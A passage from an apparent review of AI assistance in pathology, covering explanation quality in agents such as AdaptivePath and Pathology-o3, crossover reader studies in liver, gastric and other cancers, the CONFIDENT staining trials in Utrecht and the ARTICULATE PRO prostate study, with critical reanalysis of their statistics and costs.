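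Pathology-CoT has a subtler version of the same problem. The recordings show where the Stanford pathologists looked but mostly not why, so Gemini drafted a reason for each view, guided by the pathologist's spoken comments when there were any. Two pathologists from other hospitals then checked the drafts and left about 80% unchanged, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the draft first may have influenced the reviewers' judgment. The result is better described as a model's guess at one expert's thinking that another expert found acceptable, although Wang and colleagues say it captures experts' thinking.

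This matters more for Pathology-o3's explanations than for its accuracy. The detector picks the regions and the language model is not asked to justify them, so the text describes what is in a region but not why the software chose it. When Wang and colleagues shuffled a pathologist's regions, the agent's results barely changed, so for finding metastases the numbered steps work as a list of observations rather than a chain in which each finding leads to the next. The researchers caution that this may not hold for tasks such as grading.

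AdaptivePath does better on this point because it writes down its findings before choosing an answer. One model describes each view in words, and a second lists the findings for and against every possible answer. The last model receives only these notes, so the final answer can't depend on something in the image that isn't in the notes. A researcher could also easily test whether a finding, such as "solid sheets of cells", affects the answer by deleting it and running the last step again, much as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did with patches of tissue.

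The software lists findings against each answer, which HistoMapr's "Why?" panel did not do. But it treats missing features as neutral, and pathologists often reason from what is missing. For example, they call a lymph node negative because it contains no tumour cells.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Most tests of these agents score only the diagnosis, not the written reasons, so few studies directly count invented findings. Some published results provide indirect evidence.

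AdaptivePath did little better than chance on HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. Laboratories normally measure HER2 with an antibody stain and score it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. AdaptivePath had only the routine stain and got 27.9% of the HER2 questions right, while guessing among the four scores would get about 25%. Most of its correct answers were therefore probably lucky. It still produced a rationale for every answer, and the rationales for the lucky ones can't have been good reasons, however well they read.

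False alarms are a second source. When Pathology-o3 reports a metastasis that isn't there, it also writes a description of the tissue to support the finding. More than a third of its positive results on the Swedish slides were false alarms, so its users would regularly read fluent descriptions of tumour in healthy lymph nodes.

A third is how researchers score descriptions. Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues used METEOR, which mainly measures word overlap, to compare PathChat+'s image descriptions with a pathologist's. PathChat+ scored 0.294 out of 1, higher than all its rivals, which the researchers say often missed key features or got them wrong. But METEOR is a poor measure of accuracy, because "necrosis is present" and "no necrosis is present" share most of their words.

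### Tying each sentence to the tissue

Several teams now try to make the agents' text checkable. SlideSeek links findings to regions. *SlideBank* (2026) describes software that stores each view with its description and coordinates and uses these records to answer later questions about the slide. This should stop an assistant from giving two incompatible accounts of one slide, but a wrong stored description would also carry over into every answer. In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, Hong, Kao and colleagues aim for reasoning linked to evidence that a person can audit.

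A link lets the pathologist find the tissue that a sentence describes, but someone still has to check that the two match. For SlideSeek, the published evidence that they match consists of a pathologist's favourable comments on two reports. A proper test would show several pathologists a few hundred sentences, each beside its region, and count how many they reject.

*PathLoop* (2026), a system from November, adds an automatic check of the evidence against a pathology knowledge base. This could catch a report that pairs a diagnosis with features that don't belong to it. It is much less likely to catch an invented finding, because "keratin pearls support squamous carcinoma" is correct whether or not the slide contains keratin pearls.

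### Reviewing an argument

A pathologist who sees a red area on a heatmap checks whether it contains cancer. An agent's written report contains many claims, and each can be wrong on its own. The agent may have chosen a poor region, described it incorrectly, or drawn a conclusion too strong for the findings. It may also have left out a diagnosis that the pathologist would have considered. A careful reader has more chances to catch an error in a written report than in a heatmap, but checking the report takes more time.

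Wang and colleagues timed two reviewers checking drafted text, so their figures are rough. Accepting a draft took 10 to 12 seconds, which is probably too short to read all of it carefully, since a typical draft had five to seven sentences. Correcting one took 40 to 56 seconds, so a reviewer in a hurry has a good reason to accept. The average, including corrections, was 16 to 19 seconds.

The recorded viewing sessions produced between five and six pieces of text each, which would take roughly a minute and a half to check. The Stanford pathologists searched the lymph node slides in less than half that time, averaging about 41 seconds per session. The reviewers were preparing training data, and a clinical report could be much shorter. Still, for quick "find the tumour" tasks, reading the written reasons could easily take more time than it saves. They are more likely to save time for rare tumours,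 where the pathologist would otherwise have to look up the alternatives.

A written argument also draws attention to the regions it cites, as xPath's list of evidence did, and a persuasive paragraph may do so more strongly than a list of boxes. As a partial remedy, the viewer could shade the tissue that the agent never opened at high power. This would take little work, because the agent's software already handles the coordinates of every view it requests. On the thyroid slide, the pathologist would then see which stretches of the capsule still needed checking.

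## Reader studies in liver and gastric cancer: what assistance does to accuracy

A pathologist can ignore a correct heatmap or accept a mistaken report, so tests of the software alone don't show how well its users will diagnose. Researchers measure that with a reader study, in which pathologists diagnose the same slides with and without the tool. Two of the most informative reader studies tested AI on liver cancer in 2020 and stomach cancer in 2022. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but these studies still give unusually clear evidence of how pathologists respond to correct and incorrect advice.

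### How a crossover reader study works

In a crossover study, every pathologist reads every slide twice, once with the tool and once without it. Between the two readings comes a washout, a gap of several weeks that gives the pathologists time to forget the slides. The liver study worked like this:

1. The researchers divided 80 slides into eight blocks of ten.
2. Each pathologist read the blocks in the same order, with the assistant on for one block and off for the next. A random draw decided who started with it on.
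3. At least two weeks later, the pathologists read all 80 slides again, with the assistant on where it had been off and off where it had been on.

The main advantage is that each pathologist is compared with themselves, because differences in skill between pathologists can otherwise hide the tool's effect. In *Artificial intelligence-powered copilots for precision diagnosis and surgical assessment* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), nine pathologists classified 114 slides of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, and a different nine classified the same slides with AI. Junior pathologists scored 85.9% without AI and 94.7% with it. Some of that nine-point gap may be due to who was in each group, since the best and worst groups of unaided pathologists in the liver study differed by 13 points.

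Alternating the blocks also helps separate the tool's effect from the effect of rereading. In an immediate second read, like the one in *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, some of the improvement could come from looking at the slide twice. In a crossover, half the first readings are with the tool and half without, so practice and leftover memory help assisted and unassisted readings about equally. Some memory probably remains after the two-week minimum between readings, which follows a College of American Pathologists recommendation and is much shorter than the months that NaviPath's designers allowed for.

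A crossover study is still artificial. The pathologists usually get one slide per patient, with no medical history and no chance to order another stain, and no patient depends on the answer. Cancer is also much more common among the slides than in practice. It was present on 45% of the slides in the stomach study, but in only 61 of 1,660 biopsies (under 4%) during three months of routine work at the same hospital, according to Song, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*.

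### Liver cancer: the model's mistakes became the pathologists' mistakes

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 Stanford pathologists to tell apart hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma, using 40 slides of each. These are the two most common cancers that start in the liver, making up about 70% and about 15% of cases respectively. The difference affects treatment, because a liver transplant is a common option for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma.

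Unlike with most tools in the earlier sections, the pathologist chose the region, cropping a square of tumour half a millimetre wide and uploading it to the assistant. A few seconds later the assistant displayed a probability for each cancer, with a heatmap of the parts of the image that most supported each one. Two pathologists who chose different squares from the same slide could therefore get different advice.

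| Accuracy | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gastrointestinal specialists | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| 3 specialists in other areas | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 trainees | 85.8% | 89.6% |
| 2 others, one year into independent practice | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| All 11 | 89.8% | 91.4% |

The overall gain was 14 more correct diagnoses out of 880, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.184). Kiani and colleagues found a significant gain (p = 0.045) when they left out the two pathologists whose experience didn't fit the other categories. But those two were the only group that got worse, so leaving them out was bound to make the assistant look better.

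The average gain was small because it combined a large benefit from correct advice with a large harm from wrong advice. When the model was right, in 84% of readings, its advice multiplied the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3. When it was wrong, their odds fell to about a quarter of what they were without it. For a pathologist who is normally right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), correct advice would raise accuracy to about 97% and wrong advice would lower it to about 69%. Both comparisons use the same slides with and without the assistant, so the harm from wrong advice isn't just due to those slides being difficult.

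The effect was strongest on grade 3 tumours, which look least like the tissue they came from. The published percentages and totals imply these counts of correct diagnoses:

| | Without the assistant | With it, model right | With it, model wrong | With it, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 706 of 770 (92%) | 654 of 666 (98%) | 68 of 104 (65%) | 722 of 770 (94%) |
| Grade 3 | 84 of 110 (76%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

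On the difficult tumours, the assistant therefore gave no benefit overall. Kiani and colleagues suspect that pathologists relied on it more when the case was hard, which is understandable, but the model was also worse at those cases. It was right in 68% of grade 3 readings, against 86% of the others. (The drop from 76% to 31% overstates the harm, since slides that fool the model may be harder for people as well.)

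It is possible to estimate from the odds ratios how good the model had to be. Correct advice raised accuracy by roughly 6 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by roughly 23. If *p* is the share of readings in which the model is right, the two effects cancel when

6p = 23(1 − p)

which gives a *p* of about 79%. A model below that level would have made these pathologists worse on average, and the one they used was at 84%. The threshold would be different for other pathologists and other diseases, but wrong advice will usually cost more than correct advice gains, because pathologists get most cases right without help and have little room to improve.

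The pathologists scored higher with the assistant than either they or the model did alone. Kiani and colleagues conclude that software should augment pathologists, not replace them. That conclusion is reasonable for this model, which was trained on only 20 slides and was less accurate than most of its users. It doesn't settle what should happen when the software is more accurate than the pathologist.

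### Stomach cancer: more cancers found, and correct marks ignored

The stomach study is closer to that situation. Ba, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer*, recruited 16 qualified pathologists from 12 hospitals to read 110 biopsy slides, 50 with cancer and 60 without. The washout period lasted five weeks.

The assistant was a heatmap that coloured each part of the slide by its probability of being malignant. Pathologists could turn it on and off with the space bar. They saw no label or score for the whole slide, so they had to decide for themselves whether a red spot meant cancer.

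The pathologists rated each slide as malignant, possibly malignant, possibly benign or benign. From these ratings, Ba and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a pathologist rated a randomly chosen cancer slide as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For sensitivity and specificity, a rating of malignant or possibly malignant counted as a diagnosis of cancer.

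| Average of 16 pathologists | Without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.863 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | 82.75% (662 of 800 readings) | 90.63% (725 of 800) |
| Specificity | 79.90% (767 of 960 readings) | 78.23% (751 of 960) |
| Time per slide | 26.37 s | 22.68 s |

The gains in AUC, sensitivity and speed were statistically significant, while the slight fall in specificity could be due to chance. With assistance, the pathologists caught 63 more cancers and raised 16 more false alarms.

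In a hospital where 37 of every 1,000 biopsies had cancer, as in the routine work that Song and colleagues recorded, the same changes would mean about three more cancers found and 16 more false alarms per 1,000 biopsies. That balance is much less favorable, but it may still be worthwhile because a missed stomach cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary stain. Nobody knows whether the percentages would stay the same when cancer is rare.

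The heatmap helped most with cancers that are easy to overlook. On one slide, where signet ring cells were scattered among inflammatory cells, 6 of the 16 pathologists diagnosed cancer without the heatmap and 14 did with it. Less experienced pathologists also tended to gain more. Ba and colleagues suggest that these pathologists are less confident in their first impression and so more willing to change it. This helps when the model is right, but it also makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

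The heatmap saved less than seven minutes over all 110 slides. Four of the 16 pathologists were slower with it, and generally said it distracted them.

The assisted pathologists still did worse than the algorithm alone. In Song and colleagues' earlier test, on a different and much larger set of slides, the algorithm caught 99.6% of cancers with an average specificity of 80.6%. If it performed similarly here, the heatmap probably marked most of the cancers that assisted pathologists still called benign. The pathologists in this stomach study therefore seem to have trusted the software too little when it was right, unlike those in the liver study, who trusted it too much when it was wrong.

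Ba and colleagues think this happened because the pathologists saw no overall score and could choose which red areas to trust. With a score, they might have accepted more of the correct results, but probably more of the incorrect ones too.

### A correct highlight and a missed invasion

A much smaller study, *Development and application of deep learning-based diagnostics for pathologic diagnosis* (Ahn, Hong and colleagues, 2025), shows how a pathologist can get a diagnosis wrong even when the right tissue is highlighted. It covered early stomach cancers that doctors had removed through an endoscope. The pathologist must check whether the tumour has grown through a thin layer of muscle, the muscularis mucosae, into the tissue below. If it has grown at least half a millimetre into that tissue, the patient may need part or all of the stomach removed.

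The software coloured the tumour red and the muscle green, but it didn't indicate whether the tumour had crossed the muscle. Three pathologists each read 57 slides from ten patients, including seven whose tumours had crossed it.

| Invasions found, out of 7 | Without the overlay | With the overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Pathologist 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Pathologist 3 | 6 | 7 |

The total was 19 of 21 both times. Pathologist 1 missed an invasion that the overlay had marked correctly, with tumour cells 0.054 mm below the muscle. Ahn and colleagues reviewed the case and attributed the error to the pathologist's judgment. The invasion was well short of the half-millimetre criterion, so missing it might not have changed the treatment.

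With the overlay, average reading time fell from 747 to 478 seconds per patient. Pathologist 1, already the fastest, went from 517 to 282 seconds. One missed invasion can't show that speed caused the error, but it is a reason to report each reader's time and accuracy together. The unaided reading always came first, four weeks before the aided one, so some of the time saved may come from familiarity with the cases.

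Help with one feature didn't extend to others. Two of the pathologists found only one of the two tumours that had entered lymphatic vessels, whether or not they used the overlay, which didn't mark vessels. Ahn and colleagues also point to an earlier reader study of Paige Prostate, in which pathologists diagnosed a few rare prostate biopsies correctly alone but incorrectly with AI.

### Larger studies from 2025 and 2026

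Recent reader studies have used much stronger models and mostly found larger gains. One of the largest is *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight pathologists read 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, or about 450 more correct diagnoses in 5,264 pairs of readings, and their median time fell by 18.3%. The paper calls this a randomised controlled trial, but the researchers randomised the pathologists' reading conditions, not patients' care. The study is therefore strong evidence about how pathologists read slides, but it doesn't directly show what happens to patients.

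*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar crossover design for breast biopsies, frozen sections (slides prepared during surgery) and surgical specimens. With assistance, balanced accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.1%. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, four pathologists looked for cancer in lymph nodes on 105 slides, and their sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3% with assistance.

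Assistance does not always improve accuracy. In *AI for pathologists*, another lymph node study, a commercial program coloured 172 slides by the probability of cancer. It made the pathologists more efficient, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

Many of these studies also present better agreement between pathologists as a benefit. In Guo and colleagues' study, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.76. As with HistoMapr-Breast, some of that rise may only mean that everyone followed the same advice. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* gives some idea of how much this matters. With AI, the pathologists' agreement with each other rose from 0.616 to 0.736 on a related kappa scale, while their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose less than half as much, from 0.675 to 0.73.

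A better way to report such studies is to count separately the errors the AI prevented and those it caused. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) planned to do this in its crossover study of lung tumours. An average gain of eight points could mean eight errors prevented and none caused in every 100 readings, or 20 prevented and 12 caused. The second tool would worry a hospital far more, because it would lead to wrong diagnoses for patients who would otherwise have had the right one. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review of AI in liver cancer, still cites Kiani and colleagues' study as one of the clearest demonstrations of both effects.

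There seems to be no meta-analysis of the accuracy of pathologists working with AI. The nearest equivalent, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pools 23 studies of clinicians reading cancer scans. Average sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% with AI and specificity from 82% to 87%, but the overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant and results varied widely between studies. Radiology differs too much from pathology for these numbers to apply directly, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating the best single studies as typical.

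### What the explanation added

Like the HistoMapr-Breast test, these studies compare reading with a tool to reading without one, so they can't show what the explanation contributed. In the liver study, the pathologists saw the probability and the heatmap together. When the model was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis in 60 of 139 readings, and either the probability or the heatmap could have misled them. Readers in Xu and colleagues' study also saw both a probability score and a heatmap, so its gains can't be attributed to the heatmap alone.

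The two stomach studies displayed only coloured areas, which were the software's predictions for each part of the tissue. These showed the pathologist where the software had found cancer but not why, so the studies did not isolate the effect of explanation.

In the liver study, a round with the label alone would have required another 880 readings and a second washout period, which is a lot to ask of 11 pathologists.

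## The CONFIDENT trials: using AI to save extra staining

Outside reader studies, pathologists who are unsure can order another stain. *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies* lists immunohistochemistry among the checks that reduce errors but delay the report. The number of extra stains is therefore a practical measure of workflow, especially as stains are easy to count and each has a price. Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands, CONFIDENT-B for breast cancer and CONFIDENT-P for prostate cancer, tested whether AI reduced extra staining in routine work.

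### Why laboratories stain lymph nodes that look clear

When breast cancer spreads, it usually reaches the sentinel nodes first. These are the lymph nodes that fluid from the tumour drains into. The surgeon removes them, and the pathologist looks for cancer cells and measures any deposit:

- A macrometastasis is at least 2 mm wide.
- A micrometastasis is smaller than 2 mm.
- Isolated tumour cells are single cells or clusters no wider than 0.2 mm.

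Patients with either kind of metastasis usually need further treatment. Isolated tumour cells generally don't affect treatment unless the patient was treated before surgery, in which case the cells count as leftover disease.

About two thirds of these specimens contain no cancer, so pathologists often search for a long time and find nothing. Dutch guidelines require immunohistochemistry whenever the pathologist sees no tumour on the routine slides. The antibody turns stray tumour cells brown, which makes them much easier to see. Pathologists in Utrecht examine five slices of each tissue block and stain five more with the antibody if those look clear. At about €25 a stain, the nine stains for each specimen cost roughly €225.

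Extra staining gives a small return for its cost. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, Flach, Fransen and colleagues (2022) calculated that Utrecht had spent over €13,000 to find nine cases of spread among 68 breast cancer patients. Oncologists considered six of the nine irrelevant to treatment.

### How CONFIDENT-B worked

van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, describe the trial, which ran from September 2022 to May 2023. The laboratory switched between reading with and without AI every two weeks. This put 100 specimens in the AI arm and 90 in the control arm. The pathologists thought that switching from case to case would be impractical, so the researchers didn't randomise. Five breast specialists did the reading, and one of them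 read just over half of the specimens.

The software, Visiopharm's Metastasis Detection app, outlined suspicious cells in red for high probability, orange for medium and yellow for low. It also gave the width of the largest suspicious area, but did not explain its marks. Pathologists could see the outlines from the start (a concurrent read) and use them as they liked. They said they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis.

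An average slide had about seven yellow outlines, two orange and two red. Most false alarms were blood vessels, nerves or normal immune cells, which the pathologists recognised easily.

In both arms, the laboratory stained every specimen in which the pathologist saw no cancer, as a safety check. If the AI or the pathologist missed a deposit, the stain could still reveal it before the report went out.

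### Fewer stains to find cancer, but no fewer overall

The main endpoint was the share of specimens with cancer cells in which the pathologist needed the extra stain to find them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All specimens | 90 | 100 |
| Specimens with cancer cells | 34 | 25 |
| Cancer cells found only after extra staining | 15 of 34 (44%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Specimens that looked clear and so needed extra staining | 71 of 90 (79%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

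The unadjusted relative risk was 0.91, far from statistically significant. But the AI arm happened to have harder cases. Isolated tumour cells made up 44% of its positive specimens, against 21% in the control arm. After adjusting for deposit size, van Dooijeweert and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The adjustment is reasonable, because small deposits are harder to see with or without software, but the main result depends on it.

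In the last row of the table, the share of specimens needing extra staining was higher in the AI arm. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial by assuming that AI would cut this share from 82% to 65%. They report that pathologists in the AI arm had to read extra stains for a significantly lower proportion of specimens, but the paper's own counts contradict this.

This was mostly due to chance, since the AI arm had more cancer-free specimens, and the laboratory stained those regardless. A fairer estimate applies each arm's detection rates to all 190 specimens. By that estimate, about 85% of specimens would need extra staining without AI and 78% with it.

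### How much money it saved

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues put the saving at about €3,000. They estimated that extra stains for the whole trial would have cost €36,450 without AI, and subtracted the €33,275 spent. The €36,450 matches 162 specimens at nine stains each. They report that 154 specimens had extra staining, so AI avoided it for about eight, worth €1,800. The rest of the difference arises mainly because the stained specimens needed slightly fewer than nine stains on average.

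Neither figure includes the cost of the software. Utrecht bought it in a package and can't give a separate price, but several companies told the researchers that €1 to €3 per image would be reasonable. The researchers say that the €25 saved on each stain easily outweighs this. However, the laboratory would pay the fee for every image and save stains on only a few specimens. If AI avoids extra stains on seven specimens in 100, the laboratory saves about €1,600 across some 900 images, so the software would pay for itself only if it cost less than about €1.75 per image, before counting any of the pathologists' time.

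### Why the detection rates look so low

Sensitivity in this trial means the share of deposits that the pathologist recognised on the routine slides, before any extra stain.

| Deposits recognised | Without AI | With AI | Marked by the software, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |
| Micrometastases | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
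| All | 19 of 34 (55.9%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 48 of 59 (81.4%) |

The extra stain revealed the 15 deposits that pathologists missed, so those patients still got the right report despite the 56% sensitivity. The stain also sets an unusually strict standard, because it shows single cells that are almost impossible to recognise on a routine slide. Excluding isolated tumour cells, sensitivity was 70% without AI and 86% with it. Pathologists may also search less carefully when they know that a stain will follow.

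The overall gain of four points understates the benefit, since the AI arm had more of the smallest deposits. If both arms had the same mix of sizes, sensitivity would be about 47% without AI and 70% with it. But there were very few cases, and the 30-point gain for micrometastases highlighted in the abstract could easily be due to chance.

The assisted pathologists missed two micrometastases. One was in tissue damaged by heat from surgery and could not be seen on the routine slide. The software had outlined the other in yellow and orange, but the pathologist missed it. In the AI arm, the software marked 18 of the 25 deposits and the pathologists recognised 15, so they missed at least three that it had marked correctly. The researchers suggest sorting the marks into galleries by colour, because clicking through them one by one is slow.

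The software's own results were scored somewhat generously. A researcher who already knew the location of the cancer checked whether the software had marked it, and counted an outline of any colour as a mark.

The trial also couldn't detect false cancer diagnoses, because the laboratory did not run a confirming stain when a pathologist reported cancer. If the outlines had led pathologists to call harmless cells cancer, the AI arm would have needed less staining and looked more successful. There is no sign that this happened, and the AI arm had fewer positive specimens than the control arm.

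### Twenty-seven stopwatch readings

Pathologists averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. The specimens read with AI were also larger, averaging 11.7 slides against 7.5, so the time per slide fell from about 49 seconds to 19.

These figures come from 27 measurements of two pathologists, and 23 were of the same person. A researcher sat beside them with a stopwatch, and everyone knew when the AI was on. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues advise caution, partly because pathologists might search for longer without a stain to fall back on.

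The timings also make it doubtful that pathologists examined every outline closely. At the average number of outlines per slide, 11.7 slides would have more than 120 outlines, which leaves less than two seconds for each. Many outlines were probably close together, so one glance could cover several.

### CONFIDENT-P: less staining, but two changes at once

The sister trial used Paige Prostate Detect, which looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, and again alternated every two weeks. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports on 237 slides from 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. The relative risk of extra staining per detected cancer was 0.55 counted by patient and 0.41 counted by slide, both statistically significant. The trial saved 34 stains at €50 each, or €1,700.

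Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI, compared with 56% without it. The median time per slide was 139 seconds with AI and 112 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The reduction in staining is larger and clearer than in CONFIDENT-B, but the two arms followed different staining rules. According to ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), a public trial register entry, Utrecht did extra staining on all prostate biopsies in the control arm. In the AI arm, pathologists looked at the routine slide first and ordered extra staining only if they saw no cancer or wanted confirmation.

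The second rule would have reduced staining even without software, since pathologists can recognise many prostate cancers unaided. *The CONFIDENT-trial protocol* (Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023), in a draft from August 2022, assumes that they would recognise half of them. On that assumption, asking pathologists to look first would have given a relative risk of about 0.5, close to what the trial found with AI. A third arm, with staining on request and no AI, would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the rule.

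Paige, which made the prostate software, was one of the trials' two funders. *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, a disclosure page from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lists Paul van Diest, who led both trials, as an adviser to Paige.

### Which laboratories could expect the same saving

CONFIDENT-B provides good evidence that its AI tool works in daily practice. The trial ran in a single laboratory that switched between the two arms every two weeks. It included every eligible specimen in turn, and the extra stain protected patients throughout. The design is much weaker for estimating the size of the benefit, because the patients in the two arms differed by chance and the pathologists were specialists in a laboratory that had been fully digital since 2015.

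*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* offers some support, as staining also fell at all three hospitals in that study and reports came 30 hours sooner at one of them. Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026) reviewed this evidence in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* and ranked prostate pathology among the uses closest to supervised adoption. However, they found no use of AI in urology with strong enough evidence on patient outcomes, services or costs to support routine deployment.

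The saving depends heavily on how much a laboratory already stains. For prostate biopsies, Karolinska Institutet's *Thesis on clinically reliable AI for prostate cancer pathology* (2025) describes pathologists using extra staining in some unclear cases. A hospital that stains only such cases has far fewer stains to save than Utrecht did.

Practice with lymph nodes also varies within the Netherlands. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues surveyed 16 Dutch laboratories, about a third of the total. Two, like Utrecht, ordered the extra stain only after the routine slides looked clear. Twelve always did it up front, and the other two skipped it only when a metastasis was visible to the naked eye. These 14 could save more stains than Utrecht, but only if their pathologists began reading the routine slides first. As in CONFIDENT-P, some of that saving would come from the new order of work.

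The researchers project savings of €1,500 to €3,500 per 100 specimens if laboratories keep staining every specimen that looks clear. They propose staining clear specimens only for patients who had treatment before surgery, which would raise the saving to between €7,500 and €12,500. Most of this larger saving comes from giving up the extra stain as a safety check. In the trial, AI-assisted pathologists missed two of ten micrometastases, and the check found both. If that rate were typical, pathologists following the new policy would miss a micrometastasis in one or two patients per 100 specimens. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues accept some risk, arguing that the extra stain isn't perfect either, because the slices examined cover only about a tenth of the node.

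A laboratory that doesn't order extra stains for nodes that look clear would save nothing on stains by using AI. Its accuracy might improve more, though, because the unassisted pathologists in Utrecht overlooked half of the micrometastases on the routine slides, and in such a laboratory no later stain would find them.

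## ARTICULATE PRO: AI assistance for prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

ARTICULATE PRO is a larger study of the software that CONFIDENT-P tested. The staining rule stayed the same when the AI was introduced: pathologists at all three hospitals, in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, chose which cases needed extra stains both before and after. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published in May 2026, reports on 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with AI. A case is one patient's set of biopsies, averaging eight or nine slides. The hospitals tried the software as a second read at first and later as a concurrent read, so the study shows the benefits and drawbacks of each in daily work.

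### What Paige Prostate shows

Paige, a New York company, trained the software on biopsy slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, using multiple instance learning. The English hospitals used two of its modules. The first, Detect, classifies each slide as suspicious for cancer or not, and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot of each suspicious slide. The second, Grade and Quantify, estimates how much tumour there is, colours the tissue by Gleason pattern and suggests a Grade Group. It can fade out the benign tissue.

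Grade Groups run from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. A tumour made only of Gleason pattern 3 is in group 1. A tumour with both patterns 3 and 4 is in group 2 if pattern 3 dominates and group 3 if pattern 4 does.

The software therefore explains its results only by marking locations. Unlike GleasonXAI, it doesn't name the kind of gland it found, and it gives no reason for a grade beyond the coloured areas. A crosshair is quick to check because the pathologist only has to look at one spot, but a slide marked "not suspicious" has no crosshair.

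Most of Detect's misses were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a label pathologists use for a small area that looks suspicious but doesn't prove cancer. Paige did not train the software to recognise ASAP as a separate category.

### Earlier reader studies

An early version of the software raised pathologists' sensitivity from 74% to 90% on 232 slides, according to the review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) describes the later, larger test that led to the software's US authorisation. Of the 18 pathologists recruited to read 610 biopsy slides from 218 institutions, 16 finished. They read each slide alone and then immediately again with the software's output. Average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and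 specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 94.8%.

Those gains include cases where the pathologist asked for more information instead of giving a diagnosis, which the study counted as a correct answer. Raciti and colleagues report 341 wrong readings that became right with the software. The pathologist switched to the correct diagnosis in 74 of them, and to asking for a stain, a deeper slice or a colleague's opinion in the other 267. Such requests are still useful, since a missed cancer would otherwise be reported as benign, but the benefit depends on the extra test or opinion giving the right answer. Paige funded the study and employed most of its authors.

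In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, the software's specificity was 93% for single biopsy regions but 78% for whole patients, because a false alarm in any region counts as a false alarm for the patient.

In November 2021, NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technology, rated the evidence on Paige Prostate as low to moderate and asked for studies of UK patients. ARTICULATE PRO began collecting data in June 2022.

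### Four phases

| Phase | How pathologists read | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | 564 |
| 2 | Second-read pilot, to learn the software | 59 |
| 3 | Full second read, at two hospitals | 386 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 604 |

In the second read, the pathologist obtained any stains or colleagues' opinions and locked the diagnosis in the study's database before opening the AI output. If the AI output differed from the diagnosis in a way that could matter, the pathologist had to order a stain or ask a colleague before signing the report. A difference mattered if it could move a case between benign and suspicious or cancerous, or if the highest Grade Groups differed, except between groups 4 and 5, where the difference rarely affects treatment. In the concurrent read, no rule required a review.

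The researchers call the hospitals sites A, B and C to keep them anonymous. Site C gave up the full second read after 11 cases because the data entry and required reviews took too much time. The table counts those cases as part of the pilot. Some of the work was research paperwork, which a routine service wouldn't have, but the reviews would remain. At sites A and B, 142 of the 386 second-read cases (37%) met the rule for a review.

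Of the study's two main benefits, the changed diagnoses came from the second-read phase and the savings in stains and time came from the concurrent-read phase. A hospital that adopts the concurrent read therefore can't assume that the same share of its reports would improve. One that adopts the second read would probably have more work, because its pathologists will have ordered their stains before they see the software's output.

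### Twenty-one changed reports

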